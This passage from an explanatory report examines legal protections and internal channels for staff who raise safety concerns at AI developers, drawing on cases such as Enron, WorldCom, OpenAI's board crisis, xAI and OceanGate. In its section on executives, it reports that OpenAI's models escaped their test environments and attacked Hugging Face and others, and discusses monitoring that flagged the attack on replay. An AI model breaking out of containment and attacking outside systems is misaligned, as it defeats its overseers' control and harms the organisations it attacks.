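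Even safety staff have legal protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law only if the danger is large enough and of the right kind. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a risk of 49 deaths, which is too small to qualify. A risk of several hundred deaths at different times and places may not qualify either, because the deaths would not arise from a single incident. A cyberattack that a human directs does not qualify at any scale.

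More ordinary concerns are also excluded. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A danger to children who use a product is not normally a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so an employee with such a concern would need to connect it to a breach of some law to be protected.

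### What retaliation costs the company

An employer that retaliates in breach of section 1102.5 faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which goes to the employee. The Institute calls this meagre, and for a company with annual revenue of $500 million it is 0.002% of revenue. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a framework, but not to retaliation. The $10,000 penalty covers violations "of this section", so it may not apply when a company punishes a safety engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because only SB 53 forbids that retaliation.

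A lawsuit is the greater threat to the company because the penalty is added to other remedies. Under both laws, an employee who wins can ask for legal fees. SB 53 also allows a covered employee to seek an early court order against the retaliation. The court must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to speak, and it must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The order stays in force while the company appeals. Trevor Murray had no award almost fourteen years after UBS fired him, and such an order might have helped him more than any fine.

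Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and sets no time limit for claims, so the parties will have to litigate these points. The San Francisco Public Press adds that the law does not address companies taking back shares. Losing shares would hurt many AI staff more than losing a salary.

### The case for a narrow law

Business groups wanted the law to continue tying protection to reports of illegal conduct. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that this makes it clear to everyone what is protected. They wrote that researchers often disagree about what is risky and that a phrase such as "specific and substantial danger" can be read in different ways. They also objected to a special rule for a single industry.

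The point about disagreement is partly right, because a company should be able to overrule an employee's technical opinion without risking a lawsuit every time. But a company forbidden to retaliate can still reject the opinion. The letter also wrongly claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report dangers to public health, when section 806 covers fraud. The governor's own expert group had explained that protecting only reports of illegal conduct works badly for AI, because a company can release a model in breach of its safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 partly fixed this by making the large developers' safety frameworks binding.

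Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi said that if too many people could claim protection, more would use it unfairly, and that the companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them through public disputes. Another advantage, according to the Institute, is that the people responsible for handling safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports.

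SB 53 protects reports to officials and people inside the company, not leaks to newspapers, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. This weakens the worry about secrecy. The argument about expertise is better, but contractors who test models for a living have expertise too. Broader laws are also common in other industries. The newspaper compared SB 53 with the federal statutes for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that those statutes protect contractors as well as employees and cover hazards that break no law.

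### New York's wider law

New York has a general statute of this wider kind, section 740 of its Labor Law. *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate, 2022) covers current and former employees, as well as individual contractors who do the employer's work and have no employees of their own. They can report anything they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The statute sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit protection to safety staff. Permitted recipients include Congress and its individual members, state legislatures, regulators, prosecutors and courts.

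In return, New York asks employees to give the company a chance first. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to bring the matter to a supervisor's attention and allow a reasonable opportunity to correct it. California has no such requirement. The duty does not apply in five situations:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
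- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone;
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

The exceptions for concealment and for a supervisor who already knows apply in many conflicts of interest, but a conflict alone is not enough. If the engineer with the missing test worked in New York, the manager's approval of the release would not prove that the manager knew the test was missing. An earlier email in which the manager refused to run the test would be much better evidence.

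The engineer could also avoid the argument by notifying another executive with the power to order the test, keeping a dated copy, and going to a public body if nothing happened. That executive would count as a supervisor, which for this purpose means anyone in the organisation who directs the employee's work or has managerial authority to correct the violation. The statute does not define a reasonable opportunity to correct it, so the engineer would have to judge how long to wait.

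Under the New York statute, employees have two years to sue and can ask for a jury. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton. It can also make an employee pay the employer's legal costs if the claim had no basis in law or fact. An engineer who lives and works in California would probably need a real connection with New York to use the statute.

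The table shows how the two states' laws apply to reports to a state attorney general. It covers people who have reasonable grounds and, in New York, have also notified a supervisor or fit an exception.

| Person and concern | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer, skipped test that the framework promised | Yes, under SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Yes |
| Accountant, the same skipped test | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Yes |
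| Safety engineer, lawful model that could help make a biological weapon | Yes, under SB 53 if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Accountant, the same lawful model | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Safety engineer, lawful danger to ten people | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Self-employed red-teamer, skipped test | Probably not | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluation firm, skipped test | Probably not against the developer | Probably not against the developer |

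### The new laws in New York and Illinois

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, adds no whistleblower protection, so staff in New York will have to rely on section 740. Legislators removed the bill's original protections in an amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Polk, a law firm, confirms that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, contains none.

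New York's RAISE Act will help employees after it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to follow their published safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. An employee who learns that a company has failed to do either can then report a breach of New York law, without having to argue about how dangerous the failure was.

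Illinois's law is closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a covered employee in almost the same words as SB 53, so the same doubts about who qualifies will arise in Illinois. Covered employees will be able to use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois Act's version as an advance on California.

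According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, the Illinois Act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a company has broken the new law. That amendment should matter more from 2028, when the duties to publish a framework and undergo independent audits begin. If an employee in Illinois discovers a skipped test during 2027, the company may not yet have broken any duty under the new law.

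### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both listed their shares in 2026. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers listed companies and the subsidiaries whose results appear in their consolidated accounts, so staff at Anthropic and xAI can now use it, as staff at Google and Meta already could. Section 806 includes members of Congress among its recipients, which avoids the uncertainty about "federal authority" in SB 53. The listings make less difference under Dodd-Frank, because a private company can also break securities law when it sells shares, and its staff could already report that to the SEC.

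A safety problem at a publicly listed company is not in itself fraud, so the engineer would still have to tie the missing test to something the company told investors, or to an omission that made its statements misleading. A company that tells investors it has not fully tested a model may be reckless to release it, but it has not deceived them about the testing.

The engineer would also have to explain why an investor would care, which may be harder. A skipped test that could cost a very large company a $1 million penalty might seem trivial to shareholders, unless it also threatened a recall, major lawsuits or the loss of important customers. But a listed company must publish regular reports to investors, so its staff have many more statements to compare with what they see at work.

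### What Congress might change

Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law for AI. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, or security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology. Luskin notes that the bill sets no threshold of deaths or damage and would override agreements that force employees into private arbitration.

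In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley is a Republican, but the bill has supporters in both parties, so it could survive the change of control.

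Congress could also weaken the protection staff already have. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the federal attorney general to sue states over their AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" ones. The order does not repeal any state law. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, said that only Congress could override state laws and that it had twice declined to.

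The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would create federal whistleblower protections but override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that states could keep laws of "general applicability". California's section 1102.5 would presumably survive, since it applies to every industry. But if the override removed developers' duty under state law to follow their published frameworks, section 1102.5 would protect employees who reported a skipped test only if skipping it broke another rule, such as a new federal one.

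Obernolte and Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Trahan was reworking in November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. That would be safer for staff in California, but comparing strictness could be difficult if, for example, the federal law protected contractors but required employees to tell the company first.

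## When can someone else inside the company be trusted with the concern?

Most of the laws described so far protect some disclosures inside a company, so the engineer with the missing test could lawfully bypass the manager who approved the release. But a more senior executive may have a stake in the same launch, and a compliance officer may work for that executive. Before choosing whom to tell, the engineer would want to know who would investigate the concern and who could stop the investigation.

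### Who ran the inquiries at Enron and WorldCom

Sherron Watkins had foreseen the problem with the inquiry when she took her warnings about Enron to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001. Her notes advised against giving the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins because the law firm had worked on some of the deals.

Lay chose the firm anyway. Enron and the firm agreed that the firm's lawyers would not second-guess the accounting advice of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, or examine each transaction in detail. The lawyers mainly interviewed senior people. Meanwhile, a lawyer at the same firm advised Enron on the risks of dismissing Watkins and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. In mid-October the firm reported that her warnings did not warrant a wider investigation. The next day Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. A committee of Enron's board later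 concluded that the narrow terms of the inquiry had largely determined its result.

Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom and worked under the finance chief, Scott Sullivan. She could also report to the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. In spring 2002 her team found that WorldCom had recorded ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which inflated its profits. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit, but she instead telephoned Max Bobbitt, the chair of the audit committee.

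WorldCom had recently hired new outside auditors, KPMG, who had not approved the old accounts and could examine the entries without defending their own work. The committee gave Sullivan a few days to justify the entries in writing, but he did not control the inquiry or choose who ran it. He failed to persuade the committee, and about two weeks after Cooper's call, WorldCom dismissed him and announced that it had misstated some $3.8 billion.

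### What audit committees must do

About a month after WorldCom's announcement, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 301 requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for receiving and handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. Employees must be able to raise such concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee's members must be independent directors, which rules out anyone who takes consulting fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, so it does not have to rely on a firm the chief executive picked.

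A skipped safety test is not an accounting matter, so section 301 does not require the committee to take complaints about it. The committee can still choose to, and many companies run one hotline for every kind of complaint. But the law requires the committee only to set up the procedures, not to read each complaint. Staff who work for management may sort the reports first and send a safety concern back to the department it came from.

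Section 301 now applies to Anthropic and to xAI's parent, SpaceX, as it already did to Meta and to Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet. A newly listed company has up to a year before every member of its audit committee must be independent, so staff at Anthropic and xAI should check who sits on the committee before writing to it.

### What hotline records can and cannot tell us

Enron and WorldCom are extreme cases. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied ordinary ones in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), using records of more than a million internal reports at American listed companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for other businesses. Companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

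This is a good reason not to treat a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company. It may mean that employees expect someone to listen. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and managers who encourage reports may also run their companies better in other ways.

The result is even less help to someone whose complaint is about the leadership. Many hotline reports concern personnel matters in which senior executives have no personal stake, so the average across all reports could look good even if the few about executives led to no action. Fines and lawsuits also capture only the problems that outsiders discovered, so a company whose chief executive kept a complaint hidden would look the same in the data as one that had fixed the problem. A study of leaders with a conflict of interest would need to identify the reports that accused them and find out who handled each one.

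### Taking a complaint to directors

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had a complaint about the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman sat on the same board, which made the conflict of interest unusually clear. Lawyers questioned Sutskever about the complaint under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk that a jury rejected the following May. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of his testimony.

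Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman, then spoke to three independent ones: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those three directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

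Sutskever chose his recipients well, but he had checked little of the evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He did not speak to several executives whom he had described or named as witnesses in the memo. When asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had.

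In one passage, about safety, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the internal board that reviews new models before release. Sutskever conceded in 2025 that he had known about this only second-hand, and said that such knowledge should lead to further investigation.

Murati later gave a similar account herself, testifying that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass that board, and that she did not think he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When Musk's lawyer asked him about accusations of dishonesty at the trial, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The allegation may well have been sound, but formal interviews with Murati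 and Kwon in 2023 would have given the directors a much stronger basis for it.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but nearly all of them signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and other staff. Sutskever feared the company would collapse. He expressed regret and voted to reinstate Altman, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. Altman returned within days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

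Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review of Altman's dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Altman then rejoined the board.

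This inquiry was far more thorough than Enron's. Still, Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so a finding against him would have cast doubt on that settlement. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Because OpenAI released only a summary, outsiders cannot judge how the law firm weighed the evidence.

WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. WorldCom's committee acted within about two weeks, but still had outsiders check the figures and let Sullivan respond. OpenAI's directors had good reason to keep the complaint from Altman while they gathered evidence, but less reason to decide before hearing from him.

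A better process might not have changed the outcome. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff or Microsoft accept it. In Near and Miceli's terms, the directors had less power than their titles suggested. Independent directors can also come under pressure. In October 2023, after Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic, Sutskever and Altman discussed her possible departure from the board. Sutskever supported it at one point.

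### An employee who wrote to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also took a concern to directors, though he was not one himself. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account he gave in a podcast interview. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. Some colleagues and a couple of leaders read it, and most of them called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of directors.

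Aschenbrenner said that the directors then pressed management about security, that management was very unhappy with him, and that human resources gave him an official warning. OpenAI fired him several months later, after he had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers. The company reportedly considered the document sensitive because it mentioned planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that this timeline was already public. He also said that OpenAI had told him the memo was why it fired him rather than just warning him.

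OpenAI denies that. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois says in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". Woo and Palazzolo had reported, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. The alleged leak and the memo could both have been reasons, but the company denies that the memo was one. If the warning from human resources was in writing, it would be the most useful evidence on that point.

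If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the directors did what he wanted, and he was punished as a result. Directors do not run human resources, and when they question executives about a memo, the executives can usually work out who wrote it. Before raising a concern with a director, an employee can ask how the director will protect them. The director could, for example, order a security review without mentioning the memo, or tell management that the board will examine any punishment of the employee.

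The law offers somewhat more help now than it did in 2024. SB 53 requires large frontier developers in California to publish and follow their practices for protecting unreleased model weights, so staff can report a failure to follow them as a breach of that law. But the law may not protect a report to a single director. SB 53 and the older section 1102.5 both protect disclosures to someone with authority over the employee, and a non-executive director normally exercises authority only as part of the board. A memo to the whole board is therefore probably safer than one to a couple of its members.

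### What company lawyers can do

Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI dismissed him, a lawyer asked him about his views on AI, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board removed Altman. A company lawyer may be collecting evidence for the company, even if the employee expects a neutral listener.

Company lawyers in the United States usually start an interview with an *Upjohn* warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. They tell the employee that they represent the company, and that the company alone decides whether to keep the conversation confidential. It could, for example, pass the employee's answers to a regulator. An employee who hears this warning and has something to lose can ask to stop and speak to their own lawyer.

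An in-house lawyer can still help get the concern to the board. Professional rules generally require lawyers who learn of serious lawbreaking that could harm the company to take it to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary. Separate SEC rules under Sarbanes-Oxley place a similar duty on lawyers who do securities work for listed companies. A dated email to the company's top lawyer may therefore reach directors whom the employee could not approach directly. This works best if the employee names the law the company may have broken, because a danger that breaks no law may not trigger the duty.

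### Executives above the supervisor

When an employee tries to go over a supervisor's head, the supervisor may find out first. Devin Kim, an engineer at Musk's company xAI, alleges that this happened to him. He filed a lawsuit in a California state court in June 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

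Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position under Jimmy Ba, a company co-founder. According to the complaint, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba ignored his directions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed for the chatbot Grok. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also reports Kim's allegations that Ba told him AI would kill everyone anyway, and that Ba misrepresented a model's metrics to avoid an audit required by European Union rules. Musk eventually had to intervene, according to the complaint.

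In September 2025 Kim was about to give the company's leaders a presentation on safety. He alleges that Ba called him in and dismissed him before he could deliver it. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented on the suit when the two outlets reported on it. Ba left xAI in February 2026.

These are one side's allegations, and a court may find that Ba had other reasons. If Kim is right, Musk was willing to hear him, but Kim lost his job before he could present the full case. Scheduling a meeting gives a supervisor time to prevent it. If Kim had sent Musk a short written summary when he booked the presentation, it would have been harder to stop and would have helped to prove what the company knew before it dismissed him.

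The complaint also argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would break the law. This wording probably reflects the law at the time of the alleged dismissal. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so Kim has to rely on older California laws, and section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking but not reports of danger alone.

Two OpenAI employees raised concerns with top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. In emails described in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report, they warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on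 time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

Someone who simply disagreed with the two employees would probably explain why the monitoring was good enough. The executives reportedly answered by talking about the release date, which suggests that the schedule was influencing their judgement, though they may have given technical reasons elsewhere. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but accepted that it needs to move faster on security.

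Later evidence supports the employees. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. In October, OpenAI said its new monitoring system had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours in advance when run on a replay, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the developers already know what happened, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI time to intervene.

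The two employees had at least one other option inside the company, the safety committee of OpenAI's board. In September 2024 OpenAI gave that committee the power to delay a release. The newspaper's report does not mention any approach to the committee. Its members did not have to meet a launch date, so they would have been a better choice than the executives, though staff who had heard Aschenbrenner's story may have hesitated to write to directors. Executives' silence can also mislead people outside the company. Constantin describes a letter in which twenty members of Congress complain that OpenAI's earlier reply to lawmakers left out the two employees' warnings. They wrote it in response to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026.

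### SB 53's internal channel

The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires of large frontier developers is mainly for covered employees. They can use it for the same two kinds of concern that they can take to the attorney general (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI thinks other employees can most likely use it to report lawbreaking too.

The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and any action it has taken. It therefore needs a way to message people who report anonymously. Regular updates should make it harder for the company to leave a report unread. DT Next describes how an outside researcher's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official programme for software bugs until he contacted people he knew at the company. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so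 a company could send the same update for months.

The Institute considers the channel's most important feature to be that officers and directors receive the disclosures and the company's responses every quarter. This might have helped at Enron, where the directors never asked to see what Watkins had written. SB 53 requires companies to share "the disclosures", which seems to mean the reports themselves, though a company might argue that a summary is enough. Quarterly sharing could also be too slow for a concern about a release planned for next week.

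An officer or director is excluded from this sharing only if the employee's report accuses them. If an employee reports only that "nobody ran the test," the report would go to every officer, including one who had ordered staff to skip the test. An employee who has grounds to suspect a particular officer should therefore name that officer in the report.

The exclusion would not help the engineer if the manager who approved the release is not an officer. More importantly, SB 53 does not specify who should investigate. The company could ask the manager to look into the missing test, or give the job to someone who works for the accused officer. The engineer could ask in the report for an investigator who had no part in the release, but the law does not require the company to agree.

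Even an anonymous report may identify its author if it is detailed and only three people had access to the test records. The Institute also points out that an employee can use the channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe the report. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore lose their anonymity and have no protection under SB 53. The engineer is in a stronger position because the records support the concern.

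### Who reads a complaint about the chief executive?

A complaint about the chief executive is the hardest case for any internal channel, because almost everyone who might handle it works for that person. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors after the WilmerHale review, but its announcement did not name anyone who would receive a report about Altman. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a way to take reports about the executive in charge of that policy to one or more directors, but the provision did not cover reports about the chief executive.

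At Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, section 301 requires an independent committee to set the procedure for accounting complaints, including those against the chief executive. But neither section 301 nor SB 53 specifies who should receive a safety complaint about an AI developer's chief executive.

An employee can ask who investigates complaints about the chief executive, and whether the directors see the original report, without revealing a concern. A natural time to ask is when the company notifies employees of their rights. SB 53 requires frontier developers to do this for covered employees, either by a notice at work or in writing every year. The best investigator would be an independent director, or an outside firm that reports to one and has not worked on the matter before. If the investigator is the company's top lawyer or head of human resources, the employee should find out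 whether the chief executive can dismiss that person.

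## What have regulators done with warnings from insiders?

If everyone who handles complaints works for the chief executive, an employee may decide to tell a regulator instead. A regulator has no launch date to meet and no bonus at stake, although some regulators have conflicts of their own. But even an independent one may do nothing useful. Four questions help to explain why some warnings led to action and others did not:

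- Jurisdiction: does the law let the regulator deal with this company and this kind of conduct?
- Expertise: can its staff understand the report?
- Power: can it make the company stop?
- Speed: is it likely to act before the harm occurs?

### The complaint about the Titan submersible

David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, a company in Washington State that built a submersible, the Titan, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 January 2018 he gave senior managers an inspection report on the vessel's first carbon-fibre hull. He had found more than two dozen problems, and the company had resolved only nine of them, according to heise's *Deadly Titanic dive*. He was especially worried about the viewport, because OceanGate planned to take it to 4,000 metres and its manufacturer had certified it to 1,000.

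The report went to the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and four other managers. Rush had co-founded the company and piloted its submersibles, and several employees also regarded him as its safety officer. At a recorded meeting the next day, Rush told the group that Lochridge's idea of the correct approach was "fundamentally opposite" to his own. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge that day. The board would probably not have helped him, because Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* reproduces the Coast Guard's later finding that Rush had deliberately sidelined the directors, who included a retired Coast Guard admiral with no background in marine safety.

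On 6 February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. OSHA also investigates retaliation under other laws, including the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects seamen who report breaches of maritime safety rules. It could therefore examine whether OceanGate had dismissed Lochridge unlawfully, but the vessel's safety was a matter for the Coast Guard.

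OSHA responded quickly at first. The U.S. Coast Guard's *CG-004 OSHA Emails and Attachments* shows that an investigator arranged to interview Lochridge within two days. On 23 February the investigator asked whether Lochridge counted as a "seaman", and he replied in under half an hour with a description of his job. He later wrote that the company's head of human resources had resigned over the same concerns and was willing to talk, as were three well-known industry experts. On 7 March the investigator told him that the Coast Guard now knew of his complaint.

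The OSHA investigator had emailed a Coast Guard representative who used to monitor such complaints alongside other duties. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), specialists searched the agency's systems and found that the message had never arrived. Other emails from OSHA had reached the same person, who forwarded them to a successor. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard about the hull himself, and after the investigator's assurance he had little reason to think he needed to.

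On 25 June 2018 OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him, among other things, of breaking his confidentiality agreement by sharing information with OSHA. The investigator later told the Coast Guard that the lawsuit was "a big red flag", because companies sometimes use such lawsuits to frighten people into silence. Many states have laws against the practice, but Washington's supreme court struck down the state's law in 2015, and legislators did not replace it until 2021.

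OSHA never began a full investigation of Lochridge's complaint, although both sides had sent in their evidence. The investigator blamed a large backlog. Lochridge testified that eight months after he complained, a caseworker told him 11 cases were ahead of his, according to WebJosh's *Titan implosion could have been prevented, says OceanGate ex-director*. He withdrew the complaint on 13 December, explaining that the legal battle had taken an emotional toll and that he and his wife wanted it to end.

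More than 20 submersible professionals shared his concerns. In early 2018 they signed a letter urging OceanGate to follow established safety practice, but they addressed it to Rush. In May 2019 a pilot found a crack in the hull. OceanGate did not tell its customers or the government, and eventually built a new hull from the same kind of material. The new hull imploded on the way to the Titanic on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and four other people.

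The Coast Guard's investigators called the handling of Lochridge's complaint a "missed opportunity" and thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its Titanic trips. This is plausible but far from certain, because the disaster happened five years later and involved a different hull from the one Lochridge had inspected. The Titan also had no registration or certificate from any country, and its passengers dived in international waters. The investigators listed weak regulation of new kinds of submersible among the causes of the disaster.

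Still, the Coast Guard would have had a good chance to look at the vessel, because OceanGate was testing it in Everett, Washington, until April 2018, about six weeks after the lost email. An inspector who went there could have asked about the viewport, which could be understood without any new theory of carbon fibre.

The Coast Guard has since improved its communication with OSHA, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*. OSHA announced in *US Department of Labor finds Maersk Line Limited retaliated against seaman* (2023) that, under the same law, it had ordered a shipping company to reinstate a seaman who had reported safety problems directly to the Coast Guard, and to pay more than $700,000 in back wages and damages. An employee in Lochridge's position would be wise to report directly to the Coast Guard too, and to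 ask for a reply from someone there, instead of relying on OSHA, which handles the dismissal, to pass the warning on.

### Two attempts to report Theranos

Theranos, a California company, claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2014, Tyler Shultz, a young employee, came to believe that its machines gave unreliable results and that the company was misleading people about their accuracy. His grandfather George Shultz, a former U.S. secretary of state, sat on the board. Few junior employees have such access to a director, but it did not help Tyler, because George trusted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, over him and lacked the expertise in laboratory testing to judge the dispute.

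Tyler Shultz also wrote under a false name to New York State's health department, which ran a programme that checks laboratories' accuracy by sending them samples to test. He described how Theranos handled such samples, and an official replied that the practice would break state and federal requirements. But the company's main laboratory was on the other side of the country. Theranos went on testing patients, and Shultz resigned that spring.

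Erika Cheung, who left the laboratory at about the same time, wrote to a different regulator in September 2015. This was the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the main federal regulator of clinical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived later that month. As Fortune (2016) reported, CMS told Theranos in January 2016 that the laboratory's practices, including its blood-cell testing, posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety", and gave the company ten days to respond.

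In March the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2016) proposed sanctions against Theranos's laboratory. In July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, from owning or running a laboratory for two years. By then Theranos had voided two years of results from its own machines.

Cheung's letter was clearly useful, but it probably does not deserve all the credit. Dark Daily (2016) quotes CMS describing the inspection as a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was partly a periodic check. The *Wall Street Journal* had also begun publishing its Theranos investigation in October 2015, before the inspectors finished. And CMS did not confirm everything critics had alleged. In a statement on the inspection, Theranos pointed out that the regulator had made no finding on a reported complaint that a research employee deleted quality-control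 data.

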